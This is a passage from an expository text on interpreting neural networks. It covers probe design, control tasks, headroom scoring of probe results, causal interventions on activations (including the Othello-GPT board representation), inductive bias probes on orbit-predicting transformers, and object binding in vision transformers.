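The same trade-off occurs in real networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and varied the parts of computer-generated birds. They used pairs of images with and without the added feature to find its true direction. In every convolutional layer of the supervised networks they tested, the difference of means was closer to that direction than a linear classifier's weights were, but the classifier separated the images better.

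The choice of probe often matters little for readout alone. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.721 for logistic probes and 0.724 for difference-of-means probes on language models answering medical questions. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The choice matters more when a researcher wants to change the concept inside the network, because that requires the direction along which the representation itself varies.

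The difference of means can find the wrong direction. It found the right one above because each teapot had a dog of matching brightness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share. If most of the dogs had been bright and most of the teapots dim, $\theta$ would have mixed brightness with category.

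### Relations between two items

A linear probe can detect properties of one item, such as being a dog, but it works poorly for relations, such as whether two patches belong to the same object. This is because it can only add a score computed from one patch's activations to a score computed from the other's.

Suppose a unit is +1 on patches of a mug and −1 on patches of a plate. The sum is 2 for two mug patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for a mixed pair, and no threshold puts both 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. The product of the two values solves the problem, since it is 1 for matching patches and −1 for a mixed pair. A bilinear probe generalises this to many units:

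$$P(\text{same} \mid x, y) = \sigma(x^{\top} W y + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds a weight for every product of a unit in $x$ and a unit in $y$, so 1,000 units in each require a million weights. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number by building $W$ from two narrow matrices, and its probe reached 90.2% accuracy on one image network. This form of probe suits transformers, whose attention layers also compare patches by multiplying their activations.

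### Three ways to get a high score

In Li and colleagues' data, most pairs of patches come from different objects. A probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% would mean very little. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so the constant answer scores 50%. *IConE* (2026) uses it for medical images, where some classes are much rarer than others.

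Correlated properties are harder to notice. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe trained to detect whether two patches share an object may partly detect whether they are close together. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) indeed found that the probe's signal weakens with distance. Researchers who suspect a particular property can hold it fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this with position when testing probes that predict which of a language model's hidden states lead to success. Success rates vary with a state's position in the sequence, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average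 AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they use information other than position.

The third problem is that a probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. A large network can learn to recognise dogs from raw pixels, but that does not show that the pixels represent dogs. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the activations of a deterministic network contain no information that its input lacks. The network can, however, reorganise that information so that a simple probe can read it. A more powerful probe's success is weaker evidence that the network has done so.

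### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by itself. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of the language network ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

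A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the more flexible probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to a few dozen or fewer raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

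Simple probes can miss information that more complex ones find. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which another word grammatically depends, a bilinear probe scored 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. The hidden-layer probe also scored 93.0% on random rules, so its lead might come from memorisation. But even after they tuned probes for selectivity, the most accurate ones on this task had hidden layers, and they concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

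Control tasks have drawn two objections. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control tests only memorization and does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recover each word's identity from the representation, so selectivity reflects the representation as well as the probe.

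Networks with random weights are also a useful baseline. Random layers scramble their input but preserve much of its information, so a probe can often read from them whatever was already easy to read from the input. In van den Oord and colleagues' audio network, training with a two-step prediction target barely improved on this baseline. Similarly, in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes predicted the drug-likeness of 32,054 molecules with a score of 0.586 from a trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy, so the architecture and the input features account for nearly all of that result.

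However, training may have taught a network something even when a probe scores about as well on an untrained version. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Probes on ELMo's second layer had less access to word identity, so they must have drawn more on what the network had computed from context.

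Using several probes of increasing capacity also helps to locate the information. If a linear probe fails and a small nonlinear one succeeds, the layer may encode the property nonlinearly. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the best linear decoder and adds progressively larger nonlinear parts to show how much each increase in capacity improves decoding. Fitting the same decoders to shuffled targets then shows how well they can fit targets that have no real relation to the layer's activations.

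### Floors, ceilings and headroom

These controls show whether a score is suspicious, but they don't give it a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, places each score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score obtainable from simple information $O$ that the researcher specifies in advance, and the *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from the full input $I$. For a numerical target $T$, they are

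$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} .$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the uncertainty about the target that remains once $O$ is known, so both quantities are shares of explained variance, like $R^2$. The gap $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$ is the *headroom*. If a probe on the network's activations reaches $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

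$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2} .$$

Garg tested the method on small transformers that estimate an effect from several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer must infer how much the true effect varies between them. The probe's target was the studies' total precision, and $O$ consisted of their reported sampling variances. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a failure of the representation. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The recovered share was therefore

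$$\frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} = 0.78 \quad\text{before and}\quad \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} = 0.82 \quad\text{after.}$$

The new data contained less information to recover, but the transformer still encoded about four fifths of what was available beyond the floor. Headroom can also vanish because the floor is too high, which happens when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable and $O$ alone nearly determines the target.

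Garg then rescored published claims about language models. Here $O$ describes the input's surface. For names of places and people, it consists of counts of two- to four-letter sequences. For whole statements and conversations, it also includes counts of words and word pairs. Four standard decoders, one linear and three nonlinear, learn to predict the target from these counts, using only the original probe's training data. The decoder that does best on a validation split is then scored once on the test data, and that score is the floor. Computing it doesn't require a language model, so anyone with the published data can do it.

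The ceiling is harder to estimate, because predicting a city's coordinates from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data do not contain. Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive $U_H$. The floor may be too low, since a better decoder could raise it, and this would make $U_H$ too high. The shares are therefore approximate.

For places and dates, the claims come from Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted linear probes to two sizes of the language model Llama-2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Garg obtained these values:

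| Target | Floor | Probe $R^2$ (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

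The spelling of a place name alone predicts a surprising amount about where in the world the place is, but the probes recover most of the remaining information. For New York, the probes provide no evidence that the models have a map of the city, because place names there often include a borough or number that reveals the location. The 70B model's better score on New York could simply reflect better use of those cues.

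The evidence partly supports Marks and Tegmark's claim about truth. Wording alone predicts the truth of statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on such statements provides little evidence that a model represents truth. But a floor trained on the number statements is at chance (49%) on statements about what Spanish words mean, while the published probes reach 97%, so surface cues cannot explain that transfer. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and tested them on "smaller than", the probes scored only 7% on one model and 55% on another. The floor for this test is 0% because every cue reverses. Garg does not compute a share of headroom for such cases, but the raw scores do not support a general truth direction.

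The weakest case is Chen and colleagues' claim that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their best probes predicted these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy, but the wording of the conversations alone allows 92% to 98%, and each of those probes falls within that baseline's margin of error. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text reveals them by design. The accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal these attributes.

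For networks trained without text, a probe on raw pixels can provide a baseline. In Klindt and colleagues' ImageNet-X results, LeJEPA closes about 27% of the gap between the pixel score and the maximum score of 1, and DINO closes about 8%. The pixel probe was linear, so a stronger decoder might raise the baseline and lower both percentages.

### What a good probe leaves open

A probe that beats its baseline and passes its controls shows that a probe of that kind can easily read the information from a layer, but not that the network has the category the researcher had in mind. A network might have separate directions for fur, snouts and floppy ears, and a probe trained on the label "dog" could combine them into a direction that has no role of its own in the network. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same worry about coordinates and tested their probes on whole regions left out of training. Freeborn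 (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often capture real regularities through variables that differ from the natural variables of the domain.

A probe's good score also does not show that the network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with vectors from another image did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the same positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

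## Changing a representation to test whether the network uses it

In the experiment on counting networks, the researchers intervened by changing activations partway through the computation, then let the remaining layers run as usual and observed the output. This kind of intervention is most informative when the hypothesis predicts beforehand exactly how the output should change.

### Adding, removing and replacing activations

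Let $h$ be a layer's activation vector and $w$ a concept direction in that layer. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h \;\to\; h + \gamma w ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. In the earlier example with two units, the direction from teapots to dogs was (3, 0), so adding it once turns the code of a dim teapot, (1, 2), into that of a dim dog, (4, 2). If the later layers use this direction, the network should now treat the picture as a dog, and still as a dim one. Any sufficiently large push can disturb a network, so the control adds a random vector of the same length.

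Removal by projection deletes the component of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h \;\to\; h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w .$$

Afterwards, every input has the value zero along $w$. A network that relies on this direction should no longer distinguish dogs from teapots but should keep its other abilities. The control removes a random direction or one for an unrelated concept.

The result depends on the direction removed. Projecting out (3, 0) gives each dog in the example the same code as the teapot above it, so no probe can tell them apart. Projecting out the logistic probe's direction, (1, −1), moves the dogs to (3, 3) and (6, 6) and the teapots to (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), where a new linear probe still classifies six of the eight correctly. INLP therefore repeatedly fits a new probe and removes its direction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned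 World Models* (2026) lists INLP among several removal methods.

Replacement takes activations from a second input $x'$:

$$h(x) \;\to\; h(x) - P\,h(x) + P\,h(x') .$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the part of activation space that supposedly holds the concept. If $P$ is the identity, the intervention replaces the whole vector, including everything else it encodes. The control uses an $x'$ with the same value of the concept as $x$. For example, replacing one dog's category code with another dog's should not change how the network treats the animal.

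The hypothesis gains support if the output changes to what the new value implies, unrelated outputs stay the same, and the control edits have no such effect. If the edit and the control both make the output worse, the experiment shows only that the network is easy to damage. If the output doesn't change even though a probe now reads the new value from the edited layer, that is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers may recover the old value from a copy elsewhere.

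### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so to know the colour of a square, one has to follow the flips through the whole game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received only the sequence of squares on which players had placed discs, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 playable squares, and had to predict the next token. Its input did not include the rules or any description of the board. Because the tokens are symbols, the network is not strictly text-free. But no token stands for the colour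 of the disc on a square, so the network must have learned any code for the board during training.

The trained network's most probable next move was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game starting with it, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

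Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed near 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

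A nonlinear probe provides no single direction to add. They therefore changed the activations $x$ by gradient descent until the probe $p$ reported a board $B'$ on which one disc had the other colour:

$$x \;\to\; x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The procedure is the same as for training a probe, except that it adjusts the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed. A single edit was not enough. In one example, the layer after the edited one restored the disc's original colour, so the edit was repeated in every later layer.

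If $B'$ allows $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases, counting each missing or wrong move as an error. They found an average of 0.12 errors per case with the edit and 2.68 without it.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents the board linearly. Its linear probe labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and reached 99.6% accuracy. Earlier linear probes, which labelled squares as black, white or empty, had reached only 75%.

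Suppose one value is +1 for discs belonging to the player whose turn it is and −1 for the opponent's, and a second value is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when the product of the two is +1. A linear probe can only add the values, so it fails to recover the disc's colour, for the same reason it fails with pairs of patches from a mug and a plate. Representing discs relative to the player to move also suits the task, because the rules are the same for both players. Some of the network's attention heads, which collect information from earlier moves, attended only to the moves of the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's.

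With linear directions, editing the board requires only one vector addition per layer. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs and also erased them, and counted errors in the same way:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with gradient edit | Errors with added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Comparing the edited network with the unedited one is generally a weak control, but it is enough here. An edit that only damaged the network could not bring the errors close to zero, because the predictions have to match the legal moves of one particular new board.

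The readout evidence needs more caution. Garg rescored the probes against a floor based on who placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips. This floor predicts black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. The linear black/white probe reached only about 0.745, so disc placement alone can explain its score. In the relative coding, a linear probe reached 0.986 against a floor of 0.81. That is 92% of the possible improvement over the floor, since the moves determine the board and the ceiling is therefore exactly 1. Approximating the flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor, but the approximation would have to be very good to account for 0.986. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them induced the board layout, so the finding is not peculiar to one network.

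Othello-GPT's board representation does not explain everything the network does. If the network always computed the board first and the legal moves second, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found the reverse order increasingly often from about the middle of the game onwards. They suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough once few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board representation and the shortcuts.

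A removal experiment supports the same conclusion. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes single units by short rules about the board, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine". Such rules described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the units for one pattern to zero, which is a projection along those units' own axes, and used positions with only the other pattern as the control. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the target positions and 8% of the control positions. The effect is selective, but the move kept a substantial part of its probability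 in most target positions, so other mechanisms must contribute.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. They left interventions on these representations to future work, so it is still open whether the network also uses a representation of legality itself.

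### Two rule sets in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant to see what happens when one network has to learn two games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs vanish, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

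For each mixture, the researchers fitted separate linear probes to the two games and compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.95 between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, but only about 0.67 between ordinary Othello and DelFlank. They then edited the network's representation of the board in one game by adding directions from the other game's probe. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits using the game's own probe, even for DelFlank.

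Chawla and colleagues infer that the two games share one representation of the board. The steering result alone may show only that the games' directions are similar enough for steering to work. A vector with a cosine of 0.67 to the right direction still pushes two thirds as far along it, and they used a fairly large $\gamma$ of 5 in all eight layers. A rotation raises the similarity to above 0.90 in most layers, but the same procedure raises it to 0.68 even for shuffled probes.

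The evidence for a shared structure is stronger in a third mixture, where the second game, Iago, has the rules of Othello but a scrambled assignment of tokens to squares. The raw similarity between the probes was 0.03, no better than chance, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. The researchers also fitted a single rotation to pairs of activations from the two games and used it to intervene on the network. When they fed the network an ordinary Othello game and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Identifiability theorems often guarantee a code only up to a rotation, which is also how the two codes in this network differ.

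A network with one shared board still has to determine which game's rules apply. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. In positions reached by such openings, Chawla and colleagues considered the moves legal in only one of the games and measured the share of their total probability that went to ordinary Othello moves. The share was 0.48 without an edit. Adding directions to three components in the fourth and fifth layers raised it to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01, depending on the sign. As a control, they steered the attention head that had seemed second most important in the fifth layer along a direction learned in the same way, and the share did not change. This control is more demanding than a random vector because the head could plausibly have affected the share.

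### What "learning a world model" should mean

Many researchers describe the board in Othello-GPT as a *world model*, and the term has caused much argument because people use it for different things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, proposed a definition that experiments can check. Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the process that turns a state of the world into input data. Cut the network into a first part $f_1$, which computes the activations, and a second part $f_2$, which turns them into the output. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $\varphi$ and $g$ such that

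$$\varphi(s) = g(f_1(\alpha(s))) \quad \text{for every state } s \in W .$$

The function $\varphi$ simplifies the world, for instance by reducing a game in progress to the state of its 64 squares. The function $g$ is a probe, and the equation holds if the probe reads the simplified state correctly from the activations. In practice, the equation will hold only approximately.

This alone would admit trivial cases, so the proposal adds further conditions:

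| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function computes $M$ from the input | Supported for "mine" and "yours", where the floor without flips is far below the probe |
| Emergent | No equally simple function computes $M$ from the output | Plausible, since different boards can allow the same moves |
| Causal | $M$ determines some aspect of the output | Supported by the edits |
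| Causally complete | $M$ determines the whole output | Doubtful, given the late-game shortcuts |

A world model can also be *local*, meaning it works only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems have local world models at best.

The definition concerns the inside of the network, so a lookup table that perfectly predicted every position in noughts and crosses would still contain no model of the game. The definition covers only the current state of the world and does not require the network to simulate what an action would do. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a similar distinction when assessing claims that Othello-GPT understands its world. The interventions are evidence that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it for prediction. Claims that it "understands" in a stronger sense need further evidence.

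### Edited activations that no input produces

An intervention may put a network into a state that it never enters on its own. In the example with dogs and teapots, replacing the first unit's value in a dim teapot, (1, 2), with its value in a bright dog, (7, 5), gives (7, 2). Each value occurs naturally, but no photograph in the example produces both together, so the later layers had no chance to learn how to process the combination.

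*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless, because the later layers process the edited vector as they would a nearby natural one. In other cases the edit activates a pathway that stays dormant on natural inputs. The output may then change just as the hypothesis predicted, even though the network normally works differently. The paper proposes an extra training loss that keeps edited vectors closer to natural ones. On synthetic tasks, this loss made interventions work better outside the training distribution.

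The Othello-GPT results partly answer this objection. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The average error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network cannot have memorised responses to these boards, so its later layers must apply something like the general rule to the board they receive. A dormant pathway seems unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for so many new boards. But an impossible board is not the same as an unnatural activation vector, and the experiment did not measure how far the edited vectors were from natural ones. The objection applies less to the rotation in *MetaOthello*, because Chawla and colleagues fitted it to map real activations from one game onto real activations from the other.

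### Good predictions without the underlying law

A second objection is that networks predict well but have not found what generates the data. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what a transformer learns is more like Kepler's description or Newton's law.

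Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the system evolves. The researchers reasoned that a network that has learned this should use these quantities when it has to learn a new task from little data.

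Their *inductive bias probe* therefore tests how the network generalises. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose targets were simple functions of the Newtonian state, then compared its predictions on other inputs. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force, which should follow

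$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} .$$

An automatic search for the formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state as its input.

The method applies to Othello too. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the fine-tuned network's answer, 0 or 1, after the move sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the resulting board. Two probabilities matter:

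$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big) .$$

One measure tests whether the network gives the same answer for the same board, and another tests whether it tells different boards apart. A perfect score on each is 1. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on Othello had apparently made the network worse at telling boards apart.

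Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended not to distinguish between boards that allow the same next moves, which likely explains this result. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the correct set of legal moves. Training only rewarded predicting the next move, so representing differences that do not affect which moves are legal had little value.

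This is consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, which tested what a frozen network uses for its own task, while the inductive bias probe tests what a network carries over to a new one. A network can use a board code to choose moves without basing everything it learns later on that code. The inductive bias probe is more relevant to claims about a general model of the world, and these networks did badly on it.

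*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. In the released network, a linear readout recovered a token's true coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, which is too coarse for computing distances and forces.

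Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet around a fixed sun, using continuous coordinates and adding some noise to the inputs. The networks' representations depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) better than the force ($R^2 \approx 0.9$). With only two positions, they recovered the force ($R^2 \approx 0.999$) better than the ellipse ($R^2 \approx 0.9$). A network can use the force to compute the next position from two earlier ones, but two positions give it little data for fitting an ellipse.

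The networks with longer contexts also predicted the orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate networks were therefore the ones that encoded Kepler's description rather than Newton's. However, all of this evidence comes from linear probes, which cannot show that the networks with short contexts use the force to predict the orbit. Adding a multiple of the force direction to their activations would test whether they do. If they do, the predicted path should bend towards the sun by the amount that Newton's laws give for the stronger pull.

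## Objects and categories in image networks

Unlike Othello moves, which reach a network as discrete tokens, a photograph arrives as pixels that don't mark where one object ends and the next begins. An image network trained without labels has to learn both what kind of thing a patch shows and which patches belong to the same object.

### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct them. A second term in the loss favoured sparse activity. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

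The researchers then measured how well each unit separated cat faces from other pictures. The best unit, now famous as the "cat neuron", classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly. Answering "no cat" every time would score 64.8%, because about a third of the test pictures showed cats. The researchers chose the best unit and its threshold using the test pictures, which inflates the score, but the best unit in an untrained copy of the network, chosen the same way, reached only 66.0%.

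A unit for human faces was more accurate, at 81.7%. When Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a face detector found a face, the accuracy of the best unit fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple linear filter (74.0%). The unit's selectivity therefore depended on the faces in the training data, not just on the architecture. Still, a unit that classifies cats correctly three times in four is a weak detector, and these tests did not show how the network used it.

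### Object outlines in DINO's attention maps

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a separate summary vector that collects information from all the patches. The attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to this summary, so researchers can draw them as a map over the image.

In 2021, Caron and colleagues found that attention maps in the last layer of DINO trace the outlines of objects, although the network was trained without outlines or labels. They kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn masks, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The resulting score was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels, and 22.0% for an untrained network.

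Other self-supervised networks also produce such outlines. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found comparable overlap for MAE and two other self-supervised networks, and every self-supervised method tested in *ViTAMINS* (2026) separated foreground from background. Training with labels or captions seems to help less. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), the attention maps of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, gave better object masks than those of a supervised network or of CLIP, an image-text network.

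A map can outline the foreground without separating the objects in it. If two dogs overlap, the map may highlight both as one region without showing which patches belong to which dog. Linking features to the object they belong to is called *binding*, and it requires a different test.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues (a different group from the Othello-GPT researchers) trained probes to answer this question for pairs of patches in ADE20K, a collection of photographs with a mask for every object. The bilinear probe described earlier was one of several. Each corresponds to a hypothesis about how the network encodes the answer:

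| Probe | Score for patches $x$ and $y$ | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(w^{\top}x + w^{\top}y + b)$ | Each patch contributes separately |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(\sum_i w_i x_i y_i + b)$ | Particular units hold the answer |
| Full quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}Wy + b)$ | The answer is spread over combinations of units |
| Class | $p^{\top}q$, with probabilities over kinds of object | Patches match if they show the same kind of thing |
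| Identity | $p^{\top}q$, with probabilities over individual objects | The network first assigns each patch to an object |

For the last two, a classifier assigns each patch a list of class probabilities, $p$ or $q$, and the score is the probability that a class drawn from $p$ matches one drawn from $q$.

From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. The linear probe fails because it can only add two separate scores, as in the example of the mug and the plate. The full quadratic probe outperformed the diagonal probe, which suggests that the relevant information is not confined to a small set of units. It also outperformed the class probe, which suggests that the code contains more than "both patches show a car". Its advantage over the identity probe is harder to interpret, because sorting patches into a fixed set of numbered objects discards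 graded information that the quadratic probe can use. The full quadratic probe was also more accurate than the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it picks up more than overall resemblance.

The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over the 72.6% baseline of always answering "different":

| Network | Training signal | Best accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
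| DINOv2-Large | Views of the same image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | Category labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

MAE's result is weaker than it looks, because another baseline Li and colleagues tested, a single threshold on the distance between two patches' embeddings, reaches 77.2%. MAE's patch vectors therefore hardly encode which patches belong together, even though its attention maps outline objects about as well as DINO's.

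The comparison may favour DINOv2 somewhat, because CLIP had less context for each patch. The researchers enlarged the pictures for CLIP and cut them into several pieces to align the patches.

### Separating binding from appearance

Li and colleagues assume that a patch's vector is a sum of two parts,

$$h(x) = f(x) + b(x),$$

where $f$ encodes what the patch looks like in its context and $b$ encodes which other patches it belongs with. To isolate $b$, they used four copies of one picture of a red car, aligned so that all four divided into identical patches. Subtracting the vector of a patch in car A from that of the matching patch in car B should cancel $f$ and leave only $b_B - b_A$. The differences for cars B, C and D formed three separate clusters, and three dimensions were enough to separate them. The binding part therefore seems to occupy a small part of activation space.

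The same clusters could also appear if the layer recorded only where each car was. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer layer can tell two identical patches apart only by their position codes.

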